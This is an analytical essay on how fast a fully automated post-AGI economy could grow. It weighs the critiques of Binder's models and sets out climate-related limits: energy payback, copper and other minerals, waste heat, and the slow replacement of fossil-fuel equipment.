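The construction lag reduces growth because an economy that doubles every year loses a lot by waiting. In the one-product example, a six-month lag lowers the growth rate from 0.45 to 0.37, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.26. Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders commit their materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. This is reasonable for factories, since most take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but it is optimistic for any power station or storage site that takes much longer.

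### Do the returns diminish?

All these growth rates stay constant however large the economy becomes. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation's critique of Erdil and Besiroglu, objects mainly to this. If doubling every input yields even slightly less than double the output, growth eventually fades. The critique compares artificial workers with the migrant workers of Qatar, who are so plentiful that one more adds very little.

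How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose output is proportional to K^0.95, where K is capital. Once capital has grown tenfold, each machine produces 11 percent less than at the start, and after a thousandfold expansion, 29 percent less. Growth slows in proportion, but an industry could become very large before the slowdown became significant. With an exponent of 0.7, each machine produces half as much after a tenfold expansion. Trammell and Korinek note that land and other natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, which supports the higher exponent, at least while the economy is not many times its present size. The comparison with Qatar is weaker because Binder's economy builds equipment along with the workers.

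The critique is stronger against forecasts that rely on invention. Research has become harder, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this, using an estimate from the same data, and find that growth would still accelerate if the exponent on physical inputs were above 0.68. The foundation replies that returns to research would probably fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. Neither side can settle this from past data, but Binder's result does not depend on it, because the economy he models does no research.

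Another objection in the critique is that if factory owners spent all their income on more factories, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, answers that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also expects countries and companies to keep reinvesting because those that stop would fall behind their rivals. A shortage of demand is therefore unlikely for several doublings if the people who want the goods have money, but they may not, because robots could push down wages. The table's last row includes ordinary consumption, set at a little under half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest.

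### Starting from today's economy

Annual doubling assumes an economy that already has the best proportions, whereas today's has plenty of shops, offices and houses but few machine-tool makers. Binder therefore used a simpler, 71-industry version of the tables to calculate how quickly the United States could shift to the best proportions. In this model, a planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, but no industry can exceed its installed capacity and consumption cannot fall below its present level.

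Machinery and metals double within months, because the growing economy needs far more of them than the present one makes. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, so there is less to redirect towards them, and they need a lot of equipment for each unit of output. If everything runs day and night without construction lags, they double in 2.4 years. With realistic lags and saving, the first doubling takes about four to five years, and the next takes roughly half that time. For example, with half of output saved and an average lag of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 years. With only 30 percent of output saved and a lag of a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

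A saving rate above about 70 percent does not make the economy build faster, because the makers of capital goods can't expand quickly enough to use the extra savings. Scrapping existing equipment for parts saves a few months at most, since people still need most of what it produces. These timelines begin only when full automation is ready and investors start to act on it.

No real economy has such a planner. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder expects investors seeking high profits to do much of what the planner would, by outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. In one of his simpler calculations, the whole economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national income each year into an automated sector that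 reinvests everything it makes, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. A small group of determined investors could therefore start the process without a planner, as long as they could buy the inputs and keep the output.

### Wartime mobilization as a test

Governments have occasionally planned industrial production. In the Second World War, the US government allocated metals, financed factories and stopped civilian car production in early 1942. According to official US figures, American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years. Shipyards cut the time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about 230 days to about 40.

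Basic industries grew much less over the same four years. Steel output rose by about a third and electricity generation by a little over half. The economy as a whole grew by roughly three quarters, and by about 19 percent in its best year. Aircraft makers could double every year because they started small and could take workers, aluminum and factory space from the rest of the economy, while steelmakers and power companies had no larger industry to draw on.

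This matches the order in Binder's transition, in which machinery expands first and power follows slowly. It also suggests that a small climate industry, such as carbon-capture manufacturing, could double every year for a while even in the research-only case, if a government made it a high enough priority. But the war is poor evidence that the whole economy could double every year, because labor was scarce by 1943 and the country used up or lost much of its output in combat instead of reinvesting it.

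Erdil and Besiroglu prefer the example of China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. They argue that doubling the peak rate with help from AI is not far outside experience. That would still be a big step. An economy growing at 15 percent a year doubles in five years, and Binder's rate of 0.59 compounds to 80 percent a year. No large economy has come close to that, but no economy has yet been able to manufacture workers.

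### Redesigning production

Companies chose the methods in the 2017 tables when labor was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder also estimated how much faster the economy could grow if it switched to other methods that use only current or past technology.

Some of the gain comes from dropping things that only people need. A mine without human workers needs no payroll department, and a driverless truck needs no cab. Equipment could also be less durable. A machine that lasts thirty years makes sense when the economy grows at 3 percent, but if the economy doubles every year, the machine will spend almost all of its life in an economy so large that its output is a negligible share of total production. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would free resources for growth now.

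Old methods become attractive again when robots make labor cheap. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. The growth rate Binder calculates from US tables has more than halved since 1947 because companies have spent decades replacing workers with equipment.

Taking these changes together, he estimates a Von Neumann growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The most convincing change is removing what only humans need, which gives a growth rate of 0.88 with the fastest construction times. Adding better management, cheaper equipment and a shift towards more labor raises the rate to about 1.3. The figures for cheaper equipment rest on estimates by Claude, an AI model, of how far engineers could simplify each kind of machine, and no measurements support them. The fastest construction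 times also assume that permits take no time. That assumption matters at these growth rates, because once the doubling time approaches the construction lag, the lag limits growth and better machines add little.

### Before and after the robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect industry to change in three stages: AI directing human workers, then fully automated robot factories, and eventually machines built at the atomic scale.

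Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot factories would double in number about every year. They divide the $5.4 trillion of capital in US manufacturing by the $2.6 trillion of value it adds each year, which gives two years, then shorten this to allow for night work and better management. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method, so their estimate is a less detailed version of Binder's argument and doesn't independently confirm it. As a check, they note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

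Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase as robots get cheaper. They find that in most industries, costs halve after production doubles roughly one to five times. Solar module costs, for example, fall by 20 percent with each doubling, so they halve after about three doublings. If robots become half as expensive to build, their number can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar warn that this might not hold if some other part of the system, such as factory buildings, gets cheaper more slowly.

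For the atomic-scale machines, they suggest doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast when it feeds on rotting fruit, but that is not much evidence about machines that have to build a power station.

Human work under AI direction is the stage most relevant to the research-only case. Phones and cameras would let an AI watch each worker and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better organization would make firms about three times as productive, and that the manual workforce would roughly double as office workers lost their jobs and moved into manual work. Multiplying these gives roughly a tenfold increase in physical output, which a shorter version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests could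 happen "within a few years".

This is probably too high for heavy industry, because even a well-advised crew cannot get ten times as much steel out of the same furnace. Binder's figures imply that the plants that matter most for growth would produce about 1.4 times as much if they ran day and night, and a little over twice as much if they never stopped. Better management would add something to that, but any further increase would require new plants, which brings back the construction lag. AI direction could help much more on building sites, where crews often wait for materials or redo faulty work.

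### Tasks that machines cannot do

These estimates for robot factories all assume complete automation. The economist Matt Clancy doubts that this assumption is safe. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu agreed that AI would be transformative, but Clancy gave explosive growth a probability of only 10 to 20 percent, even after AI spreads throughout the economy. Besiroglu gave it 65 percent if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks.

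Clancy's argument amounts to Amdahl's law for the whole economy. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, everything gets done only twice as fast. He adds that companies have been automating tasks from dock work to arithmetic for over a century, while US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small piece of the economy, whereas AI could automate many tasks within a few decades.

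A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review shows where they really differ. If machines do all but a fraction f of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and people move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of:

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

ρ is negative and measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The further it is below zero, the worse the bottleneck. If a tenth of tasks remain for people to do and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If a quarter remain and ρ is −2, it rises only eightfold. Spread over more than eight years, an eightfold rise is less than 30 percent a year, so it would not count as explosive. If no task can substitute for another, output rises by a factor of 1/f. Binder uses this most pessimistic version when he says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

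The historical record favors Clancy more than this formula suggests. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the productivity of US capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labor and general efficiency combined. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The tasks left to people become weak links, which in their view "tame the growth explosion". Their numbers are preliminary, and the argument would no longer apply if robots could eventually do everything. Until then, the effect on climate repair depends heavily on which tasks are left. A solar factory does not need robots that can cook or teach, but if robots cannot splice cables in a wet trench or repair a pump in the desert, a shortage of people to do that work would directly slow climate repair.

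### What the model leaves out for climate repair

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and judged regulation, scarce resources and slow automation each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They see about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. On regulation, they note that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took both abroad and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Binder argues similarly that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would open in a neighboring state.

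This argument is persuasive for factories, which can go almost anywhere, but much less so for climate repair. A power line that replaces a coal plant in Ohio has to reach Ohio, so a permissive neighboring state doesn't help. The summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. Binder's model could include slower permits as longer construction lags, but it can't account for refused permits because it places no limits on where a plant can be built.

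The model also measures only how much the economy can build, not what happens to existing infrastructure. New power plants add to the existing supply, and old coal plants keep running unless somebody closes them. If the economy doubled with today's mix of fuels, emissions from fossil fuels and cement would double too, from about 38 Gt of carbon dioxide a year to about 76 Gt. Binder's fastest path doesn't account for these emissions, and the old recipes that speed it up might well burn more coal.

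Some of the shortcuts don't suit carbon storage. A short-lived machine is fine for making other machines, but a well that holds carbon dioxide underground has to stay sealed for centuries. The 2017 tables also have no entry for an industry that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Its growth would depend on how much equipment and energy it needs to remove each tonne, and nobody has yet built enough plants to know those numbers well.

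Carbon removal produces nothing that the economy can reinvest, so robots that work on it early are not building more robots. If output doubles every two years, the same share of the economy that could remove 10 Gt of carbon dioxide a year now could remove 40 Gt a year after four years. Four years of emissions at the present rate would add about 170 Gt, which the larger industry could remove in a little over four years and the smaller one in seventeen. On these numbers, it is better to grow first and remove the carbon dioxide later, provided that the growth happens and nothing irreversible occurs in the meantime. If the growth does not happen, waiting leaves the world with four more years of emissions and no industry to remove them.

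## Energy payback, minerals and waste heat

Growing first and repairing the climate later makes sense only if the growth doesn't do too much damage, which depends mostly on where the energy comes from. Every robot, factory and power plant takes energy to build. In Binder's model, the industries that supply energy are the slowest to reproduce themselves, and switching from fossil fuels to solar power makes them even slower.

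### The payback limit

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so that it pays back in ten days. If the owner of 100 such panels spends all their output on making more, the fleet gains 10 panels a day. It grows by 10 percent a day and doubles in about a week. In general:

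growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

Free labor and free steel would not remove this limit. An economy can outgrow its energy supply for a while by using energy more efficiently, but not indefinitely. In practice, growth is slower than the limit because panels wear out and people want energy for other things.

A solar fleet growing at rate *g* with energy payback time *T* uses a share *g* × *T* of its output to build new panels, and the rest is available for climate repair. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. If the fleet doubles every three years, which is close to its recent pace, building new panels takes about 23 percent of its output. If it doubled every year, that share would be 69 percent, leaving less than a third to replace coal.

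Binder calculated payback times for each industry in the US tables, assuming that robots run the plants day and night without the equipment only people need. With today's mix of fuels, oil and gas extraction is the slowest industry to pay back, at about 40 days. The whole economy could then grow at up to 1.15 a year, doubling in seven months. When he replaced the fossil fuels with electricity from ordinary solar farms, electricity generation took 1.6 years to pay back, about twenty times as long as machine tools. That caps growth at 0.64 a year. Since solar farms also need machinery and steel, which take time to make, the whole economy grows more slowly, at 0.48 a year, doubling in 17 months.

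Neither rate includes construction lags. In his essay for general readers, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than to one. Even if energy cost nothing, the rate of 1.15 would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then be the slowest to reproduce.

The gap between the growth rates of 1.15 for fossil fuels and 0.48 for solar is bad for the climate. After three years at those rates, an economy that burned fossil fuels would be about 32 times its original size, and a solar economy about 4 times. Countries that fear falling behind their rivals would be drawn to the energy source that allows the fastest growth, which with present technology is fossil fuel.

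### A solar panel that lasts a year

Better research could reverse that order by letting engineers use far less material. Most of the mass of a silicon panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, but if the energy supply doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Research probably can't do much to reduce the energy needed per kilogram of material, since the best steel and aluminum plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

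Binder's design is a plastic film that machines unroll across the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, each half a micrometer thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs infrared, an arrangement known as a tandem cell. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square meter averaged over day and night. The film converts a quarter of that, and dust, heat and wiring take a fifth of the result, leaving 40 watts. Making a square meter takes about 4.1 MJ, so the payback time is:

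4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

A complete system, with batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometer power line, takes longer, about ten days, to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and pylons.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy, a factory spreads that cost over decades of production. In a fast-growing one, most factories are only weeks old and have made very little, so each panel carries a larger share. For the system with batteries and a long power line, Binder's figures give:

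*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

where *g* is the growth rate per day, 10.4 is the payback time in days without the factories, and 154*g* is the extra time they add. The solution is about 0.054 a day, a doubling in 13 days. Allowing time to build the factories and process the materials brings it to 16 days. Binder also tried adding up to twelve days of transport at every link in the supply chain, and his designs still doubled within about a month.

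The estimate depends on several things that do not exist yet:

- All-perovskite tandem cells that work outdoors for a year. Laboratory cells have reached an efficiency of 28 percent, but nobody makes them at large scale.
- Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put in, and researchers have tested the catalyst for hundreds of hours, whereas a year has 8,760.
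- Panels, power lines, batteries and factories that all need to last only one year.
- Robots that build most factories in two to three weeks, and the hottest furnaces in up to five. Claude estimated these times, along with the materials each factory needs.
- Factories close together, with parts arriving just as they are needed, and sunny land that is ready to use.

Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, and he thinks robots and chips might limit growth more than energy would, because their supply chains are long. But the estimate leaves a lot of room for error, since the system would still double in about six weeks, before delays, even if every part took five times as much energy to make. A short lifetime also makes the film easier to test, because a one-year trial covers its whole life.

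The design is much less attractive in the research-only case, because human crews would have to collect the old film and replace the whole fleet every year instead of every 25 years. A fleet supplying 18 terawatts (TW), a little less than the world's present energy use, would contain about 1.1 million tonnes of lead. Film that lasted five or ten years might suit human crews better, even if it took several times as much energy to make.

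### Enough copper in the ground

Minerals limit growth through how much the ground contains and how fast people can mine it. Copper is probably the most important case. Average ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today, so a mine now processes roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Halving the ore's copper content doubles the rock processed per tonne of copper, and Binder assumes that it also doubles the energy and equipment needed for mining.

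Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy twice as large would therefore need roughly as much again, and mines would have to move on to poorer deposits. Binder estimates the effect as follows:

| Size of economy | Poorest copper ore in use | Effort per tonne of copper | Effort per tonne of nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Twice today's | 0.37% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
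| Five times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 | below 4 |

These increases would not slow growth much, because mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy. But the copper figure for a tenfold economy is too optimistic. Scaling up today's stock would take more than 7 billion tonnes of new copper, while geologists estimate total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock rather than in separate mineral grains that a mill can sort out, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

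By then builders would need a substitute for copper, and aluminum would work for most electrical purposes. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminum motors are about 30 percent larger than copper ones. Aluminum ore is plentiful, but smelting a tonne of aluminum takes around 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper with it would increase demand for power.

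Batteries are one of the main uses of nickel, but lithium iron phosphate batteries work without it. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific, also holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose lumps on the ocean floor, roughly twice the world's reserves on land. As of 2025 no one was mining there commercially, chiefly because the International Seabed Authority had not settled the rules.

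Dysprosium, a rare-earth metal that keeps magnets strong when they get hot, is harder to replace. It makes up 2 to 4 percent of the magnets in many electric motors and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so to get dysprosium, miners have to process 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths. A rapidly growing economy could discard or stockpile the surplus. It could also use motors without rare earths, or ferrite magnets, which store about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size. Both options would considerably increase weight and reduce performance.

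Binder's solar film needs some unusual materials of its own. The table gives the amounts in millions of tonnes.

| Material | To supply 18 TW | To supply 100 TW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 980 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 140 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Cesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | at most 0.19 |

The copper required, 16 million tonnes, is less than mines produce in a year. Reserves of iodine and cesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run short at around 100 TW. Seawater could supply practically unlimited iodine at a higher price, and chemists can probably make perovskites without cesium. But annual production would become a limit much earlier than reserves. The world produces only about 33,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so the first 1.6 million tonnes would take half a century at the present rate. The cesium market is also tiny. The United States imports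 all the cesium it uses, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*.

### Getting it out in time

A new mine takes 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production, and a refinery takes about half as long, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Langford cites in the trade publication Skillings. An economy that doubled every two years would grow 256-fold in 16 years. Unless mines could open much faster, its first few doublings would have to rely on existing mines and known deposits.

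New mines could probably open faster than they do now. Digging the mine and building the mill usually take a few years, and the rest of the lead time goes to exploration, feasibility studies, financing and permits. In the research-only case, AI could pick better drilling targets and finish an engineering study in days, but crews would still have to drill the holes and build the mill. With automated industry, a thousand robotic rigs could drill at once. Permits and local opposition would remain, and these often keep known deposits from being mined.

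Mining copper fast enough would still be hard. Doubling the world's copper stock in four to five years, the time the first doubling takes in Binder's model, would require mines to produce an average of about 180 million tonnes a year, nearly eight times current output. This is an upper limit, because much of the copper is in houses and shops that a growing robot economy wouldn't need to copy, and builders could use aluminum from the start. But even a quarter of that amount would require doubling world copper production within a few years.

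The copper industry is heading for a shortage even without explosive growth. In its latest minerals report, the IEA projects that planned mines will leave copper supply 25 percent short of demand in 2035, compared with the 30 percent it projected a year earlier. The US Geological Survey notes in *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) that shutdowns of concentrators, which separate copper minerals from rock, also affected production in 2025.

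Refining is more a political problem than a geological one. For key energy minerals other than rare earths, the largest refining country supplied an average of 72 percent of each mineral in 2025, up from 70 percent in 2023. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for the others. When China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers outside China had to slow or stop production. Dysprosium now costs about five times as much in Europe as in China.

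Other countries struggle to refine their own minerals because the equipment and experience are concentrated too, not because of price. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, so carmakers could easily afford a more expensive supplier. Building a refinery outside the leading country costs 20 percent to more than 150 percent extra. For one important step in making rare-earth magnets, there is only one equipment supplier outside China, and its machines reportedly cost over ten times as much. Even with the right machines, engineers need a long time to tune the process until the material is pure enough.

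AI might help most with the tuning, which takes a lot of data and judgement but no robots. Automated factories could then supply the missing machines. A country with enough robots and its own ore could therefore probably build a full supply chain within a few years, though one without ore would still have to import it.

### Heating the planet first

The economy could double several times on fossil energy before a fuel shortage stopped its growth. Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable, and an economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size. Geology would not limit coal use at this scale. Proved coal reserves are a little over 1,000 Gt, and burning them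 would release at least 2,000 Gt of carbon dioxide, enough for another 0.9 °C of warming.

The damage could begin early. In Binder's transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. Suppose emissions from fossil fuels and cement, now about 38 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, follow the same path. While a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its average over the period is the starting level divided by 0.69, so the two doublings add:

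38 ÷ 0.69 × 4 years ≈ 220 Gt

76 ÷ 0.69 × 2 years ≈ 220 Gt

Emissions over the six years total 440 Gt, enough for about 0.2 °C of warming. About half of that would occur even if emissions stayed at today's level. By the end, emissions would be 152 Gt a year and would warm the planet by 0.07 °C every year. Once emissions had stopped, an industry removing 10 Gt a year would need 44 years to remove the six years of emissions.

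The calculation that favored growing for four years before removing carbon dioxide assumed that emissions would stay at their present rate. If emissions grow with the economy, they also quadruple, and the larger industry would offset only about a quarter of them by removing 40 Gt a year. Waiting makes sense only if the new industry runs on clean energy or switches to it very early.

Emissions might rise less than this, because a growing robot economy would put its resources into machinery instead of flights and heated homes. Binder's light solar film would have a larger effect if its capacity could double in a month or two, because it would then outgrow fossil power as well, and competition between countries would favor the cleaner source. Developing this film soon enough may be one of the most useful things AI research could do for the climate, although manufacturers would have to produce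 enormous quantities before it made any difference.

### Waste heat

Clean energy can warm the planet too, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, which is about 20 TW. Spread over the whole surface of the Earth, that comes to:

20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion square meters ≈ 0.04 watts per square meter

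Waste heat currently has little effect on the climate. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare it with the 2.7 watts per square meter from greenhouse gases people have added. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) estimates that waste heat warms the planet by 0.012 °C. By the same estimate, a tenfold rise would add only about 0.1 °C.

A hundredfold rise in energy use would add about 4 watts per square meter of waste heat, close to the IPCC's figure for doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Scaling up the simple estimate gives 1.2 °C of warming, without feedbacks such as extra water vapor and melting ice. With feedbacks included, the IPCC estimates that doubled carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, and waste heat on that scale would probably have a broadly similar effect. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications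 for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) estimates that 7 °C of warming would take about 600 times today's energy use, again without feedbacks.

A hundredfold rise in energy use is fewer than seven doublings. It would take more than two centuries at 2 percent annual growth, but only 13 years if energy use doubled every two years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the surface to the boiling point of water after 67 years of growth at 15 percent a year. They take that growth rate from data centers, which used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and apply it to all energy. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space. Their arithmetic is sound, however, and annual doubling would reach the same point in about 14 years. Explosive growth on Earth therefore can't last much more than a decade unless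 the economy stops using more energy as it expands.

This limit applies most clearly to nuclear fission and fusion. Both release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in atoms, and a typical nuclear plant produces about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. If fusion made energy as cheap as Hassabis hopes, people might use far more of it, and the heat would eventually cancel some of the benefit of ending emissions. Fossil fuels also release heat, but their carbon dioxide would do much more harm long before the heat mattered. Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat stops warming the planet soon after the machines are turned off.

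Solar power differs because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. A panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than whatever it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add 0.3 units of heat per unit of electricity, if the Earth reflects 30 percent of sunlight without them. But they assume that panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. A real panel might convert 20 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, and then the extra heat is:

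0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 units per unit of electricity

That is half as much as a nuclear plant produces. The figure would be about right for a bright desert. Over darker farmland that reflects 20 percent of sunlight, panels that reflect 10 percent would add only about 0.5 units, and over very dark ground they would add almost none. The sunniest empty land tends to be pale, so the best sites for generating electricity are among those where panels would add the most heat.

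Solar power is also limited. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that panels on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Binder's film would supply about 300 times current use if it covered all the land on Earth, so reaching 3,000 times would require panels on the oceans, much better efficiency or both. Supplying 100 times current use would take about 50 million square kilometers of film, a third of the world's land.

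## Replacing existing power plants, vehicles and buildings

Clean power lowers emissions only when something that burns fossil fuel stops running. More than a billion machines burn it today, from power stations to home boilers, and most still work well. Capital turnover, the replacement of existing plants, vehicles and buildings, is therefore slow. Better inventions speed it up only if they give owners a reason to replace equipment early.

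### Committed emissions

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if it runs to the end of its usual life. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated a total of 658 Gt for everything in use at the end of 2018. Power stations and related plants account for 358 Gt, industry for 162 Gt, transport for 64 Gt, and homes and commercial buildings for 60 Gt. Power plants then proposed or under construction would add 188 Gt.

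A year later, IEA's *The challenge of reaching zero emissions in heavy industry* put the total for existing equipment at 750 Gt over five decades. The IPCC's 2022 assessment gave 660 Gt, but it relied largely on the same data as Tong and colleagues. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, 750 Gt would warm the planet by about 0.34 °C. *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, estimates that the world can emit another 150 Gt and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C of warming. For the same chance of staying below 1.7 °C or 2 °C, it can emit 510 Gt or 1,035 Gt, respectively.

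Some of the equipment in these estimates has since been retired, and new plants have opened. Total committed emissions have probably not fallen much, because fossil emissions are still 38.2 Gt a year and many of the plants are young. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11 years old in China and 12 in India, compared with about 40 in the United States. China accounted for 41 percent of committed emissions.

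Committed emissions are not inevitable. When Tong and colleagues varied how long power and industrial plants last and how much owners run them, the total ranged from about 200 Gt to almost 1,500 Gt. Closing these plants five years earlier would avoid roughly 70 to 100 Gt.

### How fast a fleet turns over

A simple stock model shows how long replacement takes without early closures. Suppose that every machine lasts *L* years, that the fleet has an even mix of ages and that every new sale is clean from today. After *t* years:

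share of the old fleet left = 1 − *t* ÷ *L*

If equipment lasts 20 years, half of the old fleet remains after 10 years and none after 20. Over those 20 years, the old fleet emits as much as the full fleet would in 10 years.

| Equipment | Typical life | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 15 years | 33% | none |
| Home boiler | about 20 years | 50% | none |
| Airliner | about 25 years | 60% | 20% |
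| Cargo ship | about 30 years | 67% | 33% |
| Coal plant, blast furnace or cement kiln | about 40 years | 75% | 50% |

Actual lifetimes vary. Coal plants that had closed by 2018 lasted 36 years on average, but a plant can run for 50, according to IEAGHG's *Release of ETP2020* (2020). The model also overestimates how quickly young fleets will retire. Few of China's coal plants will be 40 years old before the 2040s, so far fewer than a quarter of them will retire because of age in the next ten years.

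Norway shows how far the cars on the road can lag behind new sales. In 2024, 89 percent of new cars sold there were electric, but electric cars still made up a little over a quarter of the cars on the road.

The model can also be used to estimate the benefit of faster research. Each year that buyers still choose only the old kind of machine, they replace a twentieth of the fleet with machines that will emit for another 20 years, which commits the world to another year of the whole fleet's emissions. If AI made clean versions of everything available five years sooner, and every buyer switched at once, the world would avoid about 190 Gt of emissions, or nearly 0.1 °C of warming. That is a large benefit, but the machines already in use would still emit twice that amount before they wore out.

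Rapid growth doesn't remove the polluting machines already in use. If an automated economy doubled its fleet every two years and every addition was clean, half of the old machines would still be running after ten years. They would make up less than 2 percent of the fleet, but they would emit as much as they would have without the growth.

Early retirement reduces those emissions. If owners scrap 5 percent of the original fleet each year on top of normal retirements, the old machines are gone in 10 years instead of 20 and their remaining emissions fall by half, but factories have to make replacements twice as fast.

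Replacing road vehicles faster would require much more factory capacity. The world has roughly 1.5 billion vehicles and makes about 90 million a year. Replacing them all in five years would take 300 million a year, more than three times current production, and sales would then collapse until the new vehicles began to wear out. An ordinary carmaker would not build factories for a five-year boom. The short boom matters less in the automated-industry case, where short-lived factories already make sense.

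### When scrapping a working plant pays

Temple's point about sunk costs implies that an owner who wants the cheapest power will scrap a working plant only if building and running a new one would cost less than running the old one.

Suppose a solar farm, with enough batteries to supply power through the night, costs $1,400 for each kilowatt of panels. It lasts 25 years and delivers 2 megawatt-hours (MWh) per kilowatt each year. The yearly payment that recovers the investment with interest is:

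price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

where *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the life in years. At 7 percent interest this comes to $120 per kilowatt, or $60 per MWh. Upkeep of $7 brings the total to $67. If power from a new coal plant costs $80, the solar farm is the better choice for anyone who needs a new plant. But an existing coal plant might need only $35 for fuel and upkeep, so it keeps running.

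These numbers are illustrative, and costs vary widely between countries. They do show how far construction costs would have to fall before replacing the coal plant paid for itself:

| Conditions | Coal plant's running cost per MWh | Required fall in the price of the solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% interest | $35 | 53% |
| 7% interest, with a carbon price of $20 a tonne | $55 | 20% |
| 7% interest, with cheaper coal from automated mines | $20 | 78% |
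| 30% interest | $35 | 87% |

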